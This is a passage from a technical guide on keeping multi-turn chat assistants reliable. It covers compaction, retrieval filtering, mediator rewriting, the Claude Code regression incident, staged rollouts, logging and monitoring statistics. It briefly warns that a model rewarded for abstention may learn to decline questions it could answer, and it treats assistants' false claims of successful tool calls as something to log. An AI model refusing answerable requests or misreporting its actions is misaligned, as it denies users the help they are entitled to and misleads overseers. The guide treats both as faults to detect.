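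Asking the summariser to keep the rules isn't enough. The prompt in that test included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt aimed at standing instructions, but the summariser still kept fewer than 40% of them in chat.

Keeping standing instructions in a separate list works much better. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small model reads each user message and copies any standing instruction to a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The list kept 90 to 95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, models followed the instructions 93 to 96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% with the summary alone. The small model took about 13 seconds to read all the messages in a chat of 257 user messages. An instruction that the user has cancelled may stay on the list, so the harness also needs a way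 to remove entries.

Two other precautions cost little:

- **Keep the original request.** The harness in *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work through compaction, keeps the first task message word for word beside each new summary, along with the latest action and its result.
- **Keep the latest turns.** *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) warns that aggressive summaries also compress the newest material, so the agent has to spend time and tokens finding it again.

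Using a cheaper model to write the summaries is riskier. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write them for three larger models working on research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, so a developer should test the particular pair of models. The code that cuts or clears the history also needs tests, since a bug there can do the same damage as a bad summary.

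### Filtering retrieved text

If a misleading page caused the failure, developers can filter the search results. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) found that filtering helps much less than expected unless it removes nearly all the misleading text.

The researchers gave models a question, one passage containing the answer, and enough other passages to fill up to 128,000 tokens. Some of the other passages were misleading, in that they were on topic but didn't contain the answer, and the rest were irrelevant. As the share of misleading passages rose from zero to 100%, accuracy fell steeply at first, then levelled off. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total drop occurred as that share rose from zero to 10%.

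Gao and colleagues explain this through *attention*, the set of weights that determines how much each part of the context influences the next token. If a share *p* of the other passages is misleading, the attention on the right passage is approximately

1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb),

where *a* is the total competition if all the other passages are irrelevant and *b* is the total if all are misleading. In Llama 3.1 8B, *b* was about 340 times *a*. At *p* = 0.1, misleading passages therefore account for about 97% of the competition (34 / 34.9). Going from 80% misleading to 40% changes little because they still dominate.

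Filtering also shortens the context, which can help by itself. To separate the two effects, the researchers cut two sets of contexts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000, removing mostly misleading text from a set that began with 80% misleading text and mostly irrelevant text from a set that began with 20%. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both until about 47,000 tokens remained. Removing misleading text gave a clear extra benefit only near the end, when its share had dropped to 3%.

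The experiment tested question answering over documents, not conversation, and its contexts were far longer than a typical refund chat. A shop that retrieves two pages, one of them expired, can remove all the misleading text by deleting one page. The result matters more for an application that retrieves dozens of passages, where a filter that catches half of the bad ones may do little except save tokens. Gao and colleagues recommend improving the search so that misleading passages don't enter the context.

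A stricter search may also miss the right page, leaving the assistant to guess or reply that it can't answer. The shop should count how often the search finds the right page, as well as how often it returns a wrong one.

### Rewriting the request

A *mediator* is a second model that reads the conversation and writes one complete request, which the harness sends to the assistant in place of the history. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues tested one on the four sharded tasks with right and wrong answers:

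| Model | Full instruction | In conversation | With mediator | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's average for the full instruction, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The gains were largest on tool calls, at 40 to 46 points, and results varied less from run to run. For GPT-4o-mini, the mediator recovered more of the loss than restating at the end did, although the two experiments revealed the shards in different orders.

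The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model writes after comparing failed conversations with the complete versions of the same requests. Five examples per task were enough. Putting the raw examples in the mediator's prompt worked about as well but used 3.6 times as many tokens. Running the mediator takes at least one more model call, and the user has to wait for its output.

These rules may not suit real customers because they come from a simulated user who never objects to a wrong guess. Under one sample rule, the mediator assumes that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it, but many real customers say nothing because they are happy. Under another, it takes facts only from the user and ignores the assistant's replies. This removes the assistant's errors, but it could also make a reply like "yes, the second one" impossible to interpret.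 A shop would have to derive the rules from its own conversations, and it should record every rewritten request.

### Training for conversation

Ordinary training often rewards a model for one reply at a time, which can favour answering in full over asking a question. In multi-turn *reinforcement learning*, the model holds whole conversations, usually with a simulated user, and receives a reward that depends on how they turn out. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Waiting for a detail before answering can therefore lead to a higher reward, because the reward comes after the final answer.

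Huang and colleagues recommend this approach but don't test it. A 2025 paper by Ming Li, which Liu and colleagues cite, proposes rewards for verified answers and for *abstention* (declining to answer). A model rewarded for abstention may learn to decline even when it has the information it needs to answer.

The small models trained in *Found in Conversation* kept at least 92% of their single-message performance, the strongest results so far. The three models above kept 80 to 86% with a mediator, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

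Developers also train models to cope with compaction. Salle and colleagues note that the coding company Cursor has its Composer model summarise its own work during reinforcement learning. Such training may be one reason some models now handle repeated compaction better than others. On research tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's performance began to decline after about eight compactions, while GPT-5.4's showed no decline after 16 or more. Salle and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from training or better summaries.

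Training takes the most resources of any remedy. It requires access to the model's weights and many conversations with outcomes that software can check, and it must be repeated whenever the developer moves to a new base model. A model can also adapt too closely to the simulated user it trains with, so the final tests should use a different simulator and some real people. Most developers use a provider's model and will get this remedy by switching to a newer one.

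### Choosing the first remedy

The cause found by replaying the conversation determines what to try first:

| Diagnosed cause | First remedy | New fault to test for |
|---|---|---|
| The user gave the details over several messages | Restate them before the answer or action that matters | A withdrawn detail returns |
| The model guessed a missing detail | Tell it to ask for that detail | It asks for something it already has |
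| An earlier reply contains an error | Correct every mention of it, or summarise the reply without it | The model loses a fact that it needs |
| An old topic affects a new request | Start a new context with the facts that still apply | The model loses the order number |
| A summary dropped a standing instruction | Keep such instructions in a separate list | A cancelled instruction stays in force |
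| The search returned a misleading page | Delete the page or improve the search | The search misses the right page |
| The harness dropped or altered text | Fix the harness | Other conversations now receive different text |
| Many requests fail in pieces, even after restating | Try a mediator, then a model trained for conversation | The mediator changes what the user meant |

The developer must also test any remedy on conversations that used to succeed. In one experiment, replacing the assistant's earlier replies fixed 303 failed conversations but broke 195 successful ones. Successes usually outnumber failures, so breaking even a small share of them can cancel a large benefit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 conversations succeed. A remedy that fixes half of the failures but breaks 6% of the successes gains 50 conversations and loses 54. A developer who tested it only on the failures would miss those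 losses. As in diagnosis, the developer also needs to replay the conversations without the change for comparison.

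## Checking each release and monitoring live conversations

A fix can pass its tests and still fail when it reaches customers, and a later change to the application can undo it. In March and April 2026, three changes to the software and settings around the model made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, worse for some users.

### The Claude Code incident

Anthropic gives these dates:

| Date | Change | What users noticed | End of the problem |
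|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten delays | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Clearing of old reasoning after an idle hour | It became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | New length limits in the system prompt | Its coding got worse | 20 April |

The clearing fault matters most for context. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning as a record of why it made each edit. When a user came back after more than an hour, the harness should have cleared old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, it repeated the clearing on every later turn, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was partway through using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning for the current task.

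The bug got through several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One was a staff-only experiment that affected how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in builds meant for the public. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

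Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't tell them from normal variation in feedback. It credits the people who sent in specific examples or posted reproducible ones online.

Users are less reliable at identifying causes. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik had Claude analyse 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 session files and blamed a change that hid the model's reasoning from view. Anthropic doesn't list that change among the causes.

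The length limits restricted the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in the final reply. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the size of that evaluation, and a drop in one of several could be chance, though a similar drop in two models makes this less likely. A small test set would easily miss such an effect, since detecting a 3-point difference can take more than 1,000 paired cases.

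### The paired test that would have exposed the clearing fault

The tester runs the same coding session twice, changing only the length of a pause. In one run, the user returns after ten minutes. In the other, the tester moves the harness's clock forward so that the user returns after 61 minutes. Both runs then continue with the same five messages.

Anthropic's servers did the clearing, so the saved conversation would look complete in both versions, and the tester has to examine the requests. After the long pause, only one request should include the instruction to clear old reasoning, but with the bug all five included it. This check needs no judge or repeated runs, though repeated runs would show how much the bug harmed the work.

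The session must continue for at least two turns after the pause, because the first request after it is the same with or without the bug. The shop's coverage grid includes a test conversation with a pause, but it ends at the first reply after the customer returns, so it would have missed the bug and needs a few more turns. The test must also run in every configuration that customers use, or a change like the one to the display could hide the bug again.

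*Pull* (2026), which describes a system for choosing which earlier turns to send, reports a bug that caused a production coding assistant to lose messages after a session resumed.

### A routing fault that followed the user

A fault from the previous summer also affected some conversations much more than others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, explains that on 5 August some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which were set up for a longer context window. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

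The routing was "sticky", so once a message went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 8% of ten-turn conversations would contain a misrouted request, and nearly all of those would contain only one. With completely sticky routing, every request would be misrouted in 0.8% of conversations. The overall share of misrouted requests is the same, but the second pattern is much worse for the people affected, and a test made up of single messages would give the same result for both.

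Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Releasing changes to small groups first didn't catch it either. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. A single dated log of every change, including changes to servers, would have made the connection easier to spot.

### What counts as a change

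Because test results may not hold for a new configuration, at least these changes to a chat application should trigger new tests:

| What changed | Examples | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New version, temperature, reasoning effort | All of them |
| Prompt | Any line of the system prompt or a tool description | All of them, with and without the new line, on every model in use |
| Harness | Trimming, compaction, caching, a new software library | Comparison of the recorded requests; long and resumed conversations |
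| Memory | What the application saves, and when it adds a note | Cases where a note should apply and cases where it shouldn't |
| Retrieval | New or deleted documents, search settings | Whether the search finds the right page; questions that depend on it |

The log should also include any change of judge or simulated user. Such a change doesn't affect customers, but it can alter the reported failure rate.

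The software libraries that many applications use to translate requests from one provider's format into another's are easy to overlook. In *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran synthetic requests through five of these translators. Of 685 translations, 127 (18.5%) were valid requests but had silently lost or altered information that the new format could have kept. Some had dropped the flag that marks a tool call as failed. In a test on two Gemini models, dropping this flag cut the rate at which the model did as instructed from 30 out of 30 to none. Because the requests were synthetic, the 18.5% figure doesn't estimate how often translators lose or alter information in real traffic.

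The translators' own tests gave little protection. In the four best-tested projects, existing unit tests treated the altered output as correct for 26 of 41 types of change. The researchers' checking program, which compares the request before and after translation, found 95 of 125 planted faults and raised two false alarms in 100 harmless changes. It doesn't call a model, so a shop can run a check like this on every build at almost no cost.

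*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies unannounced updates by a provider as a type of failure that takes a day to several weeks to detect. The shop should therefore run a small set of tests every day, even when it has changed nothing.

### Fixed and fresh tests

Each release needs a fixed set of tests, reused for every version, and a fresh set that nobody has used to tune the application. The fixed set contains the conversations from the coverage grid and a test for every fault the shop has repaired. It can also include recorded cases. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes replaying 50 past cases with their saved tool results and comparing the old and new models' conclusions.

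When Zhang and colleagues reviewed a later batch of conversations with their food-ordering assistant, they found 14 new types of problem, several of which were earlier faults that had come back after a repair. The release check missed them because it failed a conversation only when the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. A shop should confirm that a failed test can block a release.

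The shop should build the fresh set from recent conversations by having the new version write the next reply in each. Williams and colleagues compared this method with OpenAI's collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. For types of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the regenerated replies predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the collected prompts. Like OpenAI, the shop should repeat the scoring after the release to learn whether it can rely on the test next time.

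Every repair adds to the fixed set and to the list of rules in the system prompt. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer's study of six weeks' work with coding assistants, replayed five past failures on a current model. Three didn't recur in any run, with or without the rule meant to prevent them. Five failures with three runs of each are thin evidence, but the experiment is easy to repeat. If removing a rule makes no difference, the shop can delete it and keep the test.

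### From simulation to a staged rollout

Nubank's paper *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes the Brazilian digital bank's full process for testing and releasing changes to its card-support assistant. The team writes down what a change should improve and by how much, then runs the current and new versions with simulated customers. If the new version meets the target, it goes into a live A/B test, in which some customers get the current version and others get the new one.

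One new version made unnecessary transfers to staff in 16.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first version. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points. But that test compared the new assistant with an older one that handled fewer kinds of request, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reducing unnecessary transfers.

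A later test is easier to interpret because it replaced the model in an existing assistant. The share of customers who finished without help rose by 8.8 percentage points (95% interval 8.0 to 9.7), and satisfaction did not change significantly. In earlier simulations, the new model had failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the old model. The team worked on that weakness before customers used the new model.

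The simulation had too few conversations in which the customer needed at most 50 words (22%, compared with 89% of real conversations). The simulated tools also left stored state, delays and side effects untested. A fault that depends on what the system stores during a pause could pass this kind of screening, so the live stage has to include a check for it.

In a staged rollout, the shop gives the new version to a small share of customers and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. It should assign each conversation to a single version, because switching versions partway through is itself a change of context. It should also compare the two versions over the same days. In OpenAI's data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's time in use than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt account for some of this variation.

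A small first stage protects most customers but can take a long time to reveal a fault in an unusual type of session. Suppose the shop has 5,000 conversations a day and customers resume 3% of them after a long pause:

| Share on the new version | Resumed conversations a day | Days to collect 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 33 |
| 10% | 15 | About 3 |
| 50% | 75 | Less than 1 |

A week at 1% would include about ten resumed conversations. The shop can stay longer at 10% or run its own test conversations, with pauses, on the live system. Each stage also has to last longer than the pauses it's meant to cover.

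The shop should write its conditions for stopping before the rollout begins, and name someone who can stop it without asking permission:

- **Serious violation.** Pause at the first confirmed case and go back to the old version at the second. If the true rate is at the limit of 1 in 1,000, two or more wrongful refunds in 100 relevant conversations would occur by chance only 0.5% of the time.
- **Higher failure rate in any group.** Pause when the number of failures passes the alert level.
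- **Unexplained change in cost, context size or handovers.** Pause until somebody has found the reason.
- **Missing logs.** Pause, because nobody can check the other conditions.

Daily checks need a stricter threshold than a single check. If the two versions are equally good, checking the accumulating results daily for ten days, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the planned checks.

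Going back to the old version doesn't repair conversations that already contain a wrong promise. The shop has to find the affected customers and correct what the assistant told them.

### What to log

There is no standard way to monitor these systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, both conducted by the US standards agency NIST. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, its infrastructure, its interactions with people, security, legal compliance and wider social effects. The report documents problems but doesn't prescribe a method. Workshop participants were unsure what to measure and what to do when a measurement looked wrong. A shop has to answer both questions for itself, and can start from its written requirements.

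For each request to the model, the log should contain:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt, harness and documents, and any experiments running | Links a failure to a change |
| The context, or enough to rebuild it | Allows a replay |
| Input tokens for each part of the context, and the share already in the cache | Reveals silent cutting or clearing |
| Turn number, time since the last message, compactions, changes of model, server | Defines the groups to sample |
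| Tool calls, their results and the final state of the order | Exposes false claims of success |
| Handover to staff, and any new contact within a week | Suggests that the problem remained unsolved |

Token counts can show that a chat's history was cut even when the saved transcript has no sign of it. *RADAgent* (2026), an assistant that runs genetics software, shortens its history only after saving each message, so the saved text is never trimmed. An uncut history can only grow, so the developers looked for drops in the number of input tokens from one turn to the next. They found 24 cuts in 7 of 267 transcripts, with a total loss of 194,178 tokens. If a shop's assistant attaches a policy page to one question and removes it afterwards, the total falls even when no history is cut, so the log needs a separate token count for the history.

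A rise in cost can also signal a fault. The clearing fault in Claude Code kept changing the start of the request, so the servers couldn't reuse their stored copy of it. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of cache use in resumed sessions might have shown the fault within days.

### Why the overall failure rate hides a fault

Suppose 5% of the shop's conversations normally fail. A new fault raises the rate to 30%, but only in the 3% of conversations that customers resume after a pause. The overall rate becomes

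0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 30% = 5.75%.

If the shop draws 1,000 conversations at random and people label all of them correctly, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The rise of 0.75 points is about one standard error, so it looks like ordinary variation. Only about 30 of the 1,000 conversations come from the affected group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the shop would need about 14,000 labelled conversations before the change and another 14,000 after it.

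If the shop instead labels 200 resumed conversations, it should expect about 60 failures, up from 10. That increase is large enough to notice without a statistical test. Even the imperfect judge from the scoring example, which catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good conversations, would show the difference. The share it flags would rise from 13.5% to 31% in the resumed group, but only from 13.5% to 14.0% overall.

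This only works if the shop chose the right group in advance. Reasonable groups are conversations that were long, were resumed, were compacted, changed topic or model, used stored memory, or ended in a refund. In the pilot for *MonitrLLM* (2026), which asked people whether their chats had succeeded, conversations with follow-up messages failed 2.5 times as often as single questions, and failed chats had about twice as many user messages as successful ones. Some of this is surely because people keep writing when the first answer is no good, so it doesn't show that length causes failure, but long conversations are still worth checking as a separate group because more of them fail.

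The shop still needs a plain random sample to estimate the overall rate and to find faults in groups nobody thought of. If every conversation belongs to exactly one group, the shop can also calculate the overall rate with the formula above, multiplying each group's failure rate by its share of traffic and adding the results.

An alert level should produce few enough false alarms that people still respond to it. If a group normally fails 5% of the time, a sample of 200 labelled conversations will contain 20 or more failures by chance about 0.3% of the time. A shop that sets its alert at 20 failures and checks eight groups every week would therefore get about one false alarm a year. The alert would catch a rise in the failure rate to 15% about 98% of the time, but a rise to 10% only about half the time. Combining several weeks of results helps detect the smaller rises.

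### Signals from customers, and their limits

Labelling takes time, so the shop also needs signals that software can count in every conversation:

| Signal | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The customer repeats a question | The assistant hasn't answered it | The customer is double-checking |
| The customer makes a correction, such as "No, November" | The assistant lost or changed a detail | The customer made the mistake |
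| The assistant asks for the same detail again | The harness dropped part of the history | The first answer was incomplete |
| The customer leaves | The customer gave up | The customer had what they needed |
| The conversation goes to staff | The assistant couldn't cope | The policy requires a person |

The detector in *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a study of early warnings in support conversations, looks for similar signs: frustration, repeated problems and an agent who can't help. Because these signals can also have innocent explanations, their frequency is not a failure rate. They are most useful for comparing versions and choosing which conversations to read.

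They also miss every failure that the customer doesn't notice. A customer who is wrongly told that the refund will be £45 may thank the assistant and leave. Measures of how smoothly a conversation runs don't catch these failures either. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, automatic scores for coherence and stability stayed level or rose while accuracy fell, because a model that has settled on a wrong figure can go on using it consistently. Reviewers should therefore also read some conversations that show no warning signs and that the judge passed. Suppose the judge above scores 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are failures. It passes 865, including ten of the failures, so a reviewer will find about one failure in every 87 passed conversations.

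People should also use the product themselves. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working assistant whose 4,286 tests and 827 other checks all passed during most of its silent failures. People found about 70% of those failures by looking at the product as a user would. The sample favours this result because it consists of failures that the tests had missed.

In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), the developers built an automatic observer to take over some of this work. It caught all six known faults when they returned but none of four new kinds. It raised no alarms in its first 12 days of live use, so the paper rightly reports its live accuracy as undefined. The shop can therefore use software to watch for known faults while people look for new ones.

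### Privacy limits

Complete logs make replay possible, but they also contain names, addresses and anything else customers mention. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its investigation in 2025 because engineers had limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Removing names isn't always enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity could let an outsider identify a user.

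A workable compromise is to keep different records for different lengths of time. The shop might keep token counts, versions and signals for a year, and full contexts for 30 days. When a customer reports a bad answer, the shop can use the report form to ask for permission to keep that conversation longer. The drawback of deleting text early is that if a fault takes six weeks to surface, the shop can no longer replay the original conversation.

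### Turning live failures into tests

A confirmed failure should become a test before anyone repairs it:

1. A person checks that the reply breaks a written requirement.
2. The tester replays the conversation to find the cause.
3. The tester replaces personal details with invented ones, keeping whatever might matter, such as the number of days between two dates.
4. The tester adds the required answer and a paired version without the suspected cause.
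5. The shop runs the test on the faulty version, where it should usually fail, and on the repaired one, then adds it to the fixed set.

The shop shouldn't let live conversations rewrite the assistant's instructions automatically, because one customer's false claim could become a rule. In the customer-service system that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes, live records go only into review queues and replay sets. Staff who take over a conversation can see the assistant's attempted reply and the evidence it retrieved. They label that evidence as part of their normal work, so the labels come from the conversations that the assistant couldn't handle.

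Those labels come from failures that somebody noticed, so the shop should occasionally check what its tests miss. Ye and colleagues sorted failures of a Chinese chatbot into six types, then checked how much those types covered by drawing another 2,000 conversations, each with at least four user messages. They found that some of the real problems fit none of the six types.

### Evidence for an outside reviewer

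A company that buys an assistant, an auditor or a regulator usually can't run all these tests. Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence. A reviewer can turn this into specific requests:

| Ask for | Look more closely if |
|---|---|
| Written requirements, with severities and tolerated failure rates | The developer wrote them after the tests |
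| The exact configuration tested, and a dated list of changes since | The live prompt, model or harness is different |
| Paired results with intervals, numbers of cases and runs, and the cases that got worse | There is only one average score |
| Separate results for long, resumed and compacted conversations | Every test is short or takes place in one sitting |
| The judge's error rates against human labels, and the simulator's results against real people | The only evidence is agreement between two models |
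| The release record, with the stopping conditions and every pause or reversal | No test result has ever delayed a release |
| Live failures, with the number of conversations in which each could have happened | There are counts of incidents but no totals |
| Past incidents: who noticed, how long it took, and which test now covers each | Customers found most of them and no new tests followed |

The reviewer should also choose something to check in person. For example, they could pick 20 recent conversations at random and ask the developer for the context the model was given for the last reply in each. If the developer can't produce that context, nobody can diagnose a failure in those conversations.

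A reviewer can also ask for a drill, a more demanding check in which a fault is deliberately added to a test copy of the application. For example, the harness could drop the customer's first message after a pause. The automatic observer's developers did something similar when they disabled its detectors to prove that each one mattered. The application developer's staff shouldn't know which fault to expect. The time until somebody reports the fault is direct evidence of whether the monitoring works.
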